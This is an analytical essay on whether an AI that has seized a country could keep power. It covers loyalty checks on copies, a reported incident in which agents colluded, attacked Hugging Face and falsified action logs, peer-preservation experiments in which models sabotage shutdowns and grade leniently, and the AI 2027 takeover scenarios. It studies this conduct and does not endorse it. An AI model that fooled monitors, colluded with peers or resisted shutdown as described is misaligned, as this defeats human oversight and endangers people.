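The delay could help humans, but how much depends on when it comes. Before a seizure, it gives the company's staff more time to notice that something is wrong. After a seizure, the staff can no longer switch anything off, so an AI ruler that puts off its own upgrade helps humans only if they, or someone friendly to them, can use the time to catch up.

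### How a ruler could check its subordinates

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed reply to the claim that an AI regime would collapse from within. They accept that individual systems might drift but argue that this need not make the whole institution drift. Their simplest measure is to regularly reset digital minds to an earlier state that the institution has already tested, which leaves less time for drift. For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution can start fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them debate the answer.

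Some jobs need months of accumulated context, so frequent resets would ruin them. Finnveden and colleagues propose overseeing these jobs with supervisors that have seen less of the work and are therefore less likely to have drifted. A supervisor may not be able to judge whether an engineer's design is good, but it can refuse designs that look catastrophic. Several systems with slightly different backgrounds can also decide the same question independently and take a majority vote, which removes effectively random drift.

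Testers can check a copy's loyalty by placing it in a simulated crisis and watching what it does. If the testers are at least as capable as the copy, they should notice any clue that would reveal the test. A more capable successor might notice clues that its testers missed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than the last and having many testers, with more computing power, check each one.

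Testers cannot simulate every situation. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something that it can recognise but testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that they don't know how to factor. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems whenever an unprecedented input appears, and using transparency tools that read a system's internal computations. These tools might reveal that a system was trying to work out whether it was being tested, or might let testers change its beliefs to make it certain that it was not. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build highly transparent AI.

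If all else failed, the institution could forbid its systems from considering ideas that had caused trouble, or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this than of their claims about preserving information and defeating outsiders.

All of this assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that people setting up such an institution would face an easier version of the problem because they would only need AI of roughly human ability. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods.

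They leave aside the case of an AI that has just seized a country, which would have only some of these advantages. It could use itself as the trusted original, so it wouldn't have to write its goals down. But while it still had rivals, it would have to avoid slow methods and couldn't ban better systems elsewhere. The risk from insiders should therefore be highest early on and fall if the AI becomes dominant.

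Resets also don't remove a copy's goals about itself. If a copy resists deletion because it wants to survive, it will still want to survive after a reset. The AI would have to redesign its subordinates to care about the regime or the original system instead, which would raise the successor problem again in a milder form.

### When the checkers share a flaw

Redundant checking works only to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose five checkers examine a subordinate that has turned against the regime. Each has a 10 per cent chance of missing the defection, and the regime goes by the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five miss it is

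10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 per cent. If all five have the same flaw and miss exactly the same defectors, the chance is still 10 per cent, and the regime has gained nothing from four of its checkers.

Real checkers would probably fall between these extremes. If 2 per cent of defectors exploit a blind spot common to all five checkers, and the remaining mistakes are independent, the majority misses about 2.5 per cent of defectors. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 2 per cent.

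The regime could instead act whenever one checker objects. If the checkers' mistakes were independent, only one defector in 100,000 would escape. But if each checker wrongly accuses 5 per cent of loyal subordinates, at least one of the five would accuse about 23 per cent of them. Removing everyone accused would badly damage the regime's workforce, and would also give loyal subordinates a reason to rebel if they cared about their survival.

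Shared flaws among the defectors make the problem worse. If 100 out of a million copies defected for unrelated reasons, checkers with a 10 per cent miss rate might leave about ten undetected, and those ten would have no particular reason to cooperate. If the same information led all 100 to defect, one blind spot could let them all through, and they would agree about what to do next. Copies of a system that are checked by other copies of it are the most obvious candidates for this kind of failure.

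### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The best evidence on how large numbers of AI instances behave together comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and while looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages in a shared internal system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with an investigator from Redwood Research.

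About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. The incident is therefore fairly close to the case of one AI and its copies.

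In some ways the agents were very cohesive. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Several volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. Some tried to recruit agents that had little budget left and so had less to lose.

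But some self-interest remained. One agent proposed a device that would send the others information about the scoring after an agent had finished. When its turn came, it decided the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own result and removed the device. A goal that refers to "me" would look roughly like this in practice, although one decision is weak evidence of what the agent wanted in general.

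The agents also got in each other's way. One asked for shared work to be left alone, then found that somebody had overwritten it. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents started signing messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR's *Brief independent investigation* also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

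The figures of 700 out of 1,200 and 90 per cent of 533 both leave out the many agents that never used the board, so they don't measure how often copies of an AI stay loyal. The agents that did use it had a common interest, since one good method of cheating would have helped them all, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They had no ruler to obey and no captured country to divide. METR's inquiry covered only a few days of activity and did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

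Subordinates can cooperate with each other without being loyal to their ruler. OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and intended them to work alone, but within hours they had formed their own organisation. An AI that gave its copies separate tasks might find them cooperating against it just as readily if it kept them from getting what they wanted.

In the same incident, the agents developed a way to make their action logs show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, and the agents showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning. Still, a regime that checked its subordinates' loyalty only by reading their action logs would have been relying on records that some of these agents had learned to falsify.

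METR's own AI reviewers are an example of checkers that share a flaw. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and described a malicious change as harmless, and the reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer, running the same model, to look again, it made the finding less accurate by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer was lying but could not rule out deliberate deception in their work.

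### Experiments on models that protect other models

Controlled experiments can separate some of the motives that the incident mixed together. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and reported that all of them sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. The prompt did not mention protecting anyone. Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the model received an ordinary task and learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it came across.

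*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes the original study's six scenarios in detail. In two of them, the model had to grade another AI's work, and an honest grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. A third added a settings file in which the model could disable the shutdown. A fourth compared the model's conduct when it believed humans were monitoring it with its conduct when it believed they weren't. In the last two, the model managed files on a server that was about to close, and it could copy the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to safety, against its instructions. Potter and colleagues also varied the history between the two AIs, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

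Models generally did more for peers they had worked well with. The most dramatic figure comes from Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*, which reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown of a trusted peer 99.7 per cent of the time. That figure needs caution because the replication's results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers no longer got their published values when they ran the model again. The replication tested five of the models and mostly found the same trend, with results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 10 points of the originals. It claims to confirm only the direction of the effect, and its main text gives 50 runs per condition while its table of settings gives 100. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the original team, also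 reproduced the behaviour inside Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools used for real programming work.

The grading scenarios most resemble a loyalty check because one AI is asked to report honestly on another. A ruler's checkers might be similarly lenient towards subordinates they had long worked with. Checkers with no shared history might be stricter, but the AIs in the experiments showed some leniency even towards peers with a poor record.

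According to Fortune, the researchers suggested that models may be generally averse to harming other agents, or may feel "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication offers some evidence on this. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the level of protection did not differ significantly between humans and AIs.

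That result is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, at least in these models. It slightly supports the hope that some copies would be reluctant to act against humans after a seizure. But a colleague facing dismissal poses no threat to the model, while people trying to retake a country would want to switch it off.

The replication also followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct barely changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1 per cent. But copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving differently when unmonitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A ruler that tested only for weight copying would have missed that rise and thought its training was working.

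In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models protected their peers less often, though the decline was uneven. Larger models may have learned their safety training better, which would make very capable subordinates easier to trust. They may instead have been better at recognising a test, which would make such subordinates harder to check.

### Who would take power from the AI

A successor or a group of copies that removed the AI would usually rule in its place, but humans' chances of benefiting would depend on how the removal happened. A successor that betrayed its maker would probably do so because it was more capable, and it would inherit the drones and data centres intact, so humans would face a stronger opponent. A long fight between two groups of copies would give humans a better chance, because each side would be destroying the other's forces and either might want human help. Humans would still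 need some organisation and weapons of their own to turn the fight into a lasting return to power.

Drift also adds risk gradually, while successors add it at each upgrade. If every upgrade had a 5 per cent chance of producing a disloyal system that took over, the chance of at least one such takeover across ten upgrades would be about 40 per cent. An AI that made all ten upgrades in its first two years would face nearly all of that risk in those years. An AI that refused to upgrade would avoid it, but would risk being overtaken by a rival system abroad.

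## Judging the threat from rival AI systems

An AI that kept its own copies loyal and avoided risky upgrades could still lose power to an AI that someone else had built. The danger from such a rival depends first on how close the two systems were in ability when the first one seized control. If they were close, they might fight, agree to divide what they controlled, or merge into a single system. A fight could give humans a way to regain power, but a deal or a merger might leave them facing a stronger ruler than before.

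### How close the leading systems are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only slightly more than three months. According to The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

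The scores Epoch AI published with this analysis run to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. They were effectively tied, since each score had an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in its separate index.

The count of 17 probably overstates how often one company overtook another, because it includes every change in the leading model, even when both models come from the same company. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later.

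Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are another source of rivals. An AI that seized a country could shut down a competing company there, but it couldn't recall files that people abroad had already copied. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

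The lag may be longer than this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it warns that faults at the companies hosting open models may make those models look worse in private tests than they are. The best Chinese models seem to be in a similar position. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months older.

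An AI that seized power under these conditions would probably have one or two rivals a few weeks behind it and several others a few months behind. But this estimate comes from comparing only models that outsiders could test, and a company may have a much stronger one in-house. It is also a poor guide to who would win a fight, which would depend on computing power, weapons and human support as well as ability.

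### How a lead of weeks could become decisive

A short lead matters little while research moves at its usual speed. It matters more once AI systems do the research themselves, because the leader can use its better system to build the next one sooner, and so on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. A follower seven weeks behind on the same path lacks whatever the leader achieved in the last seven weeks. The table uses multipliers from the scenario to convert two of Epoch's gaps into years of research without AI's help.

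| Progress multiplier | System in the scenario | What a seven-week lead is worth | What a four-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Agent-1 | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 20 | Safer-1 | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 70 | Agent-4 | 9 years | 23 years |
| 200 | Safer-3 | 27 years | 67 years |

The lead can also grow. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are about equal in December 2027, but the American company has five times as much computing power. By February 2028, AI has sped up American research 200-fold and Chinese research 150-fold, so each further month adds 50 months of research at the old speed to the American lead. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, has used this reasoning to explain why it has only one leading American company.

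Gatlen finds this inconsistent, because the Chinese company DeepCent stays fairly close to the leader while Google DeepMind and Anthropic disappear from the story. He expects several American companies to stay competitive. They could learn from the leader's released models, its papers and the staff they hire away from it, and no company can quickly expand its supply of elite researchers. The largest companies also have enough political influence to stop the government from merging them into one.

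The debate over whether one AI would dominate is older than these scenarios. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), reviews the case for dominance made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, because employees pursue their own interests and messages pass through more layers. An AI might avoid both problems and might also keep secrets better. Even a rival that learned the leader's method would need time to switch to it, and the leader might use that time to disable the rival.

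Wu replies that the leader might run into diminishing returns and slow down while others catch up. Some rivals might also work in secret, so the leader wouldn't know whom to disable. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and having the bomb first did not let the United States control the Soviet Union. A rival needs only enough strength to block the leader, which is usually easier to get than the strength to dominate.

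These replies are weaker if AI does the research. With a multiplier of 70, the leader could do the research from those six and a half years in about five weeks, but building the factories would take longer. In *AI 2027*, a robot economy takes about a year to double in size. A rival that already had missiles or drones could therefore remain dangerous for months after falling hopelessly behind in research. Gatlen similarly argues that DeepCent's AI could persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb their data centres, or try to convince the world to shut both systems down.

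### Why two rivals might prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight at all, given that war destroys things that both sides want. If they agree about who would probably win, they could divide the prize in line with those odds and save the cost of the war. Gatlen applies this reasoning to Agent-5, the leading American system in *AI 2027*, and DeepCent's AI. He supposes that a fight would destroy both with a probability of 50 per cent, and that otherwise Agent-5 would be four times as likely to win. They could instead agree to a lottery that deletes one of them:

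| Outcome | If they fight | If they hold the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Each system doubles its chance of control. Any lottery that gives Agent-5 between a 40 and 90 per cent chance is better for both than a fight, so they would have plenty of room to bargain. They could also divide territory or computing power, which would suit a system that prefers a guaranteed part to a gamble for everything.

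Fearon argues that countries fight anyway partly because each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has a reason to bluff. Another reason he gives is the commitment problem, in which one side expects to become stronger and cannot convince the other that it will still honour an agreement once it does.

Suppose Agent-5 is improving so fast that in six months it would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a fight with its rival. It would then have no reason to accept a deal that gave the rival more than 5 per cent of what is at stake. But the rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it fights today, so it does better by attacking at once unless something will hold Agent-5 to a deal made now. Rapid progress could make a small lead decisive, and it therefore also gives the weaker AI a reason to fight early.

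### The joint successor in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the two systems find a way around this problem. The scenario is evidence of what some experienced forecasters find plausible, but not of what real AI systems would do.

Agent-5 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended. By the end of 2027 it is advising much of the American government, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Because people could still switch it off, Agent-5 avoids open conflict and gathers power by being useful.

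The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. In 2028 it recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and that they need Agent-5's help to respond, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments hand over more of their armed forces and build special economic zones full of robot factories. By the end of the year these factories produce a million robots a month.

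In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. Their AIs propose that a single successor replace them both, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for both countries to flourish. The AIs design it and its hardware together, and each country replaces the chips that run its old system under international monitoring. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, and it has no rival. It waits until 2030, when it has built a robot economy so large that human land is in its way, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

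In this story, a second powerful AI makes matters worse for humans. They have probably lost control before the AIs start to negotiate, and they give their own AI so many weapons because they fear the other country's.

### The treaty in the 2026 scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and DeepCent starts about six months behind. Agent-4, a misaligned system at the leading company, expects its makers to discover its misalignment and shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, hoping to gain computing power and an ally.

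DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and it agrees with Agent-4 to something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout DeepCent's operations, and the new entity is far more capable than Deep-1 was alone. Agent-4 also helps improve Deep-1, which the company renames Deep-2.

The American government orders Agent-4 shut down in the United States and puts most of its resources behind Elara-3, an AI from another company that turns out to be aligned. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to other countries. It publishes its own weights for anyone to run, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Some put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

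In November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. They could wait and gather more weapons, but the United States has far more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 much more capable than they are, so they try to provoke a war. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the American response is limited.

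Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly and offer to let it do as it likes with the Earth if it shares the rest of the universe with them. They negotiate and agree that Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 gets 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

The side that would probably lose a war therefore gets three quarters of the prize. The odds of victory only partly explain how the AIs divide it. Elara-3 wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause, and it prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. Its opponents expect the United States to make them irrelevant if they do nothing, so they are more willing to risk destruction.

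Elara-3 reports all this to the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about a public treaty to control AI weapons. The three AIs design a new system, also called Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space.

To do that, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, the countries rely on cruder methods. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, and hope that hidden computing power stays below 5 per cent of the total. The treaty could collapse at any point, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attempt a takeover if it does. The treaty holds, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 is running on most of the chips.

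Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said this sequence felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. AI Futures Project also considers it plausible that the deal would fail. It followed the version where the deal holds largely because that was easier to model.

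The two scenarios should not count as independent predictions of a deal. The idea of Consensus-1 in the second came from the first, after drafts with different endings ran into problems. The deals also come at different stages. In the 2026 version, no AI has seized control yet, and humans keep the Earth because one of the negotiators is on their side.

### Whether the AIs could trust each other

Gatlen doubts that rivals could carry out such agreements, even though he thinks they would often want to. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that DeepCent's AI would have enough leverage to make a deal worthwhile for Agent-5 if negotiating cost nothing. The difficulties he raises are practical:

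- The weaker AI would have trouble checking whether the stronger one was designing the successor honestly. Gatlen compares this to a market for used cars in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. To cover the risk of deception, the weaker AI might demand more than the stronger one would give.
- In the lottery, each AI would need proof that the loser had really been deleted, but neither would want to give the other the means to delete it early. There would be no stronger third party to run the draw.
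- A successor would have to combine two sets of values that may be tangled up with everything else in each system. Gatlen puts the chance that it would take Agent-5 more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately at about 90 per cent.
- A long negotiation would give human overseers time to become suspicious, or give a third AI time to overtake both.

The difficulties are real, even though these probabilities are guesses. Agent-4 has reasons to distrust a successor it designs alone, and stronger reasons to distrust one it designs with a rival.

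AI Futures Project describes two ways to keep AI partners from betraying each other. While the partners are weak, they can stay dependent on each other. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither could take over alone, so neither gains by betraying the other. Once one side might become strong enough to win by itself, they need something that binds them both, and an enforcer they design together could do this. Similarly, people accept a government's rule because it stops their neighbours from robbing them.

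An enforcer would solve the commitment problem only after it was in place. During the year of chip-making in the 2026 scenario, the AIs have to rely on inspections and physical limits instead, and either side could still cheat. The AIs also have to align the enforcer with their agreement, and even in the scenario they aren't entirely confident they have succeeded.

The checking problem may be worse. The AI Futures Project explains that world leaders in *AI 2027* wrongly trust Consensus-1 because they are far less intelligent than the AIs that designed it. DeepCent-2 might be just as easy to deceive about Consensus-1, since it is only mildly superhuman at the start of 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond human genius in every field by the middle of that year. A joint enforcer is more believable between systems of similar ability, because each could understand the other's contribution to the design.

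A merger without a new successor avoids some of these problems, but it turns an outside rival into an insider with its own goals, and insiders removed most of the human autocrats in Svolik's data. Even so, rebel movements that share power after winning have often been stable, so a merged regime need not be fragile. It would, however, have given up part of its power to gain that stability.

### Whether an AI would rather deal with humans

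A rival AI that wanted to remove the holder could look for human allies instead. This possibility came up in the debate over Vitalik Buterin's response to *AI 2027*. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people could build defences to protect many of them from Consensus-1. One of his conditions was that the world's physical security, including defences against drones and disease, should be run by local authorities that were not all controlled by Consensus-1.

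Critics accepted that this might prevent Consensus-1 from destroying all opposition in one strike, but they doubted that it would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even with a power grid that could survive hacking, France, for example, would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

One reply was that a single AI might not control even the American armed forces, because a government might buy its military AI from several companies and run different units on different systems. The critics answered that separately developed AI systems could all be misaligned, and might then cooperate to overthrow humans and divide the gains.

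The disagreement then turned to why the AIs would side with each other. A single group of AIs that defected to the humans could expose all the rest. Humans can also make promises that courts will enforce, whereas an AI that is breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to believe its promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. Humans might not have to offer much, because an AI that values each additional resource less than the last could be satisfied with a modest amount. A few people might be able to provide that without everyone else's agreement.

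The sceptics thought humans were unlikely to make such offers, even when an offer would prevent a takeover. An AI that wanted much of the universe would be unlikely to settle for a small share. If several AIs accused one another, humans might be unable to tell which was lying. The AIs might also arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they would not have to rely on promises.

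Both sides have a point, but humans' advantage depends heavily on whether the seizure has already happened. Before it, they can back a promise with courts, bank accounts and working governments. Afterward, the holder may control all of these in its own country. Foreign governments could still make credible offers, at least while they had territory and computing power that a rival AI needed. An alliance between a foreign AI and a foreign government may therefore be the most dangerous challenge to a holder that has seized only one country.

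### What each outcome would mean for humans

If humans control the rival and can still switch it off, its victory would return power to them directly. AI Futures Project thinks an aligned AI would have some advantages in such a contest. It can tell the truth about its goals, which is easier to defend than a lie, and humans who recognise that it is being truthful can give it more computing power. But a misaligned AI can use methods that an aligned one would refuse, and it doesn't have to ask permission. This freedom helps it most in fields such as biological weapons, if attack proves easier than defence.

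If neither AI sides with humans, their best chance of regaining control may be a fight that weakens both systems. On Gatlen's figures, a fight gives humans a 25 per cent chance if they would regain control in half the cases where both systems are destroyed. If the war also wrecked power grids and killed millions of people, leaving humans able to govern in only one in ten of those cases, their chance would be 5 per cent. Under the lottery, humans have no chance unless they can remove the winner later. The AIs gain by avoiding the destruction of both, which is what would have given humans a chance.

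Wu is more hopeful about a lasting rivalry. A single AI could exterminate humans whenever it liked, but if several AIs were competing, some might protect humans, for example because their extermination would benefit a competitor. Humans might even regain some power. This is a good reason to prefer several rival AIs to a single one, but Wu's argument assumes that the rivals keep obstructing one another, and a deal between them would stop that.

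The signs of a fight, a deal and a merger would differ in several ways:

| What to look at | Fight | Deal | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Each AI destroys or captures the other's data centres | Each keeps its own, within limits that both observe | Each runs on the other's hardware, or one successor replaces both |
| Advice to governments | Each AI accuses the other and offers evidence | AIs on opposing sides recommend the same treaty | AIs on opposing sides recommend the same successor |
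| Need for human help | High, and rising for the side that is losing | Falls once the AIs trust the enforcement | Falls as the merged system gains ability |
| When humans could exploit it | Until one side wins | Until the enforcement works | Until the merger is complete |

A sudden jump in one system's ability could be another sign of a merger. In the 2026 scenario, American intelligence notices that DeepCent has a vastly better AI than it had two months earlier but doesn't learn that Agent-4 is the reason.

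Hostile words and growing arsenals are poor evidence that rival AIs are fighting. In *AI 2027*, the two countries build up their forces throughout 2028 while their AIs secretly cooperate. Losses that an AI would not accept for show, such as the destruction of the data centres it runs on, are better evidence, but even those can come shortly before an agreement. In the 2026 scenario, the attack on the data centre is on 4 December, and governments sign the treaty before the end of the month.

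## Judging what states and populations could still do

States and populations are the challengers that matter most for reversibility, because a victory by either would put humans back in charge. But such victories account for only about a quarter of the removals in Svolik's data on human autocrats. A foreign state has weapons and power stations that the AI doesn't control, and a population has skills that the AI may still need. Both advantages could shrink as the AI consolidates control.

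### What a government abroad keeps

In the scenario of one seized country, the neighbouring states still have all their soldiers, power stations and data centres on the first day, along with any AI systems that obey them. Some also control part of the chip supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI effectively turns capital into labour, because a large group of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce. A country's power would then depend on how good its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them on. Taiwan is central to making those chips, so an AI that seized a country without its own advanced chip factories could find that nobody would sell it more chips.

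An embargo would take time to work, since the chips already in the data centres would keep running. It would also work better against some countries than others. If an AI seized the United States, and the country had the lead in computing power that it has in *AI 2027*, the AI might outgrow the states trying to contain it.

Foreign governments might not all want to contain the AI. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, some of them adopt the escaped Agent-4. An AI that offered its neighbours cheap medicine and military advice might persuade some of them to stay out of any coalition against it.

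If a coalition did invade and win, a human authority would again command the country's armed force and could switch off the AI. That would meet the standard for reversal even if the occupying army stayed for thirty years, though the people living there might not consider the takeover reversed.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would survive a seizure

Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why states might attack one another's AI projects. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It has four steps:

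1. A state tries to build AI that would let it dominate all the others.
2. If it succeeds and controls the AI, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control of the AI, every state is in danger.
3. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. They could degrade the AI's training with a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centres.
4. The state expects this and doesn't try.

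Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. They point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers.

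The theory is about preventing a seizure, and only part of it applies afterwards. Neighbouring states would still have the motive in the second step, perhaps more strongly than before. But sabotage that delays a training run would leave the AI in control of the country. To remove it, states would have to destroy or capture its hardware, which its drones would be defending. The threat of an attack might restrain an AI whose only copies were in a few known buildings, but would have less effect on one with backups abroad.

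A made-up example shows how the motive to attack could fade. Suppose a neighbouring government believes that the AI has a 30 per cent chance of eventually conquering it. It values its present position at 100 and being conquered at 0, so waiting is worth 70. If it attacks, retaliation will destroy a tenth of what it has. A successful attack would end the danger and leave it with 90, while a failed attack would leave the danger unchanged and its position worth 63. The government does better by attacking if it expects at least a 26 per cent chance of success. If the AI spends a year dispersing its hardware and that chance falls to 20 per cent, the government does better by waiting, even though it still sees a 30 per cent risk of being conquered.

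Retaliation matters even more. If the AI had captured a nuclear arsenal and could destroy half of what the neighbour had, an attack would be worth at most 50, and even certain success would not justify it. Anyone judging a scenario should therefore ask early whether the seized country has nuclear weapons and whether the AI can use them.

New weapons could eventually remove the threat that foreign states pose to whoever has seized control. Hendrycks and colleagues list some that advanced AI might make possible, including ways to track nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack. They distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would let its holder decide rivals' fate. Foreign states could no longer seriously challenge the holder of a strategic monopoly, but they would have a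 reason to attack before anyone gained one, so the danger from them may rise before it falls.

### RAND's three options against a rogue AI

States would have a harder problem if copies of the AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do in that situation, alone and at short notice. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumed an AI that threatens people on a large scale and can function without human maintainers, and considered only technical measures with global reach.

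| Option | What it could achieve | Harm to humans | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations in space | Damage electronics and power grids over wide areas | Long power failures, and possibly a nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Shutting down the internet | Slow the AI's spread and hinder contact between its copies | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | Very hard to do, and would contain the AI without eradicating it |
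| Specialised AI released against it | Use up its computing power or delete its copies | Less damage to infrastructure, but people might lose control of the new AI too | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

The first option relies on the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At peak strength it could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The pulse from one explosion exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

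Other nuclear powers would see all this as a first strike unless they had agreed to it beforehand. It might also hurt humans more than the AI. Humans would destroy the power grid and communications they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might survive through shielded robots or backups.

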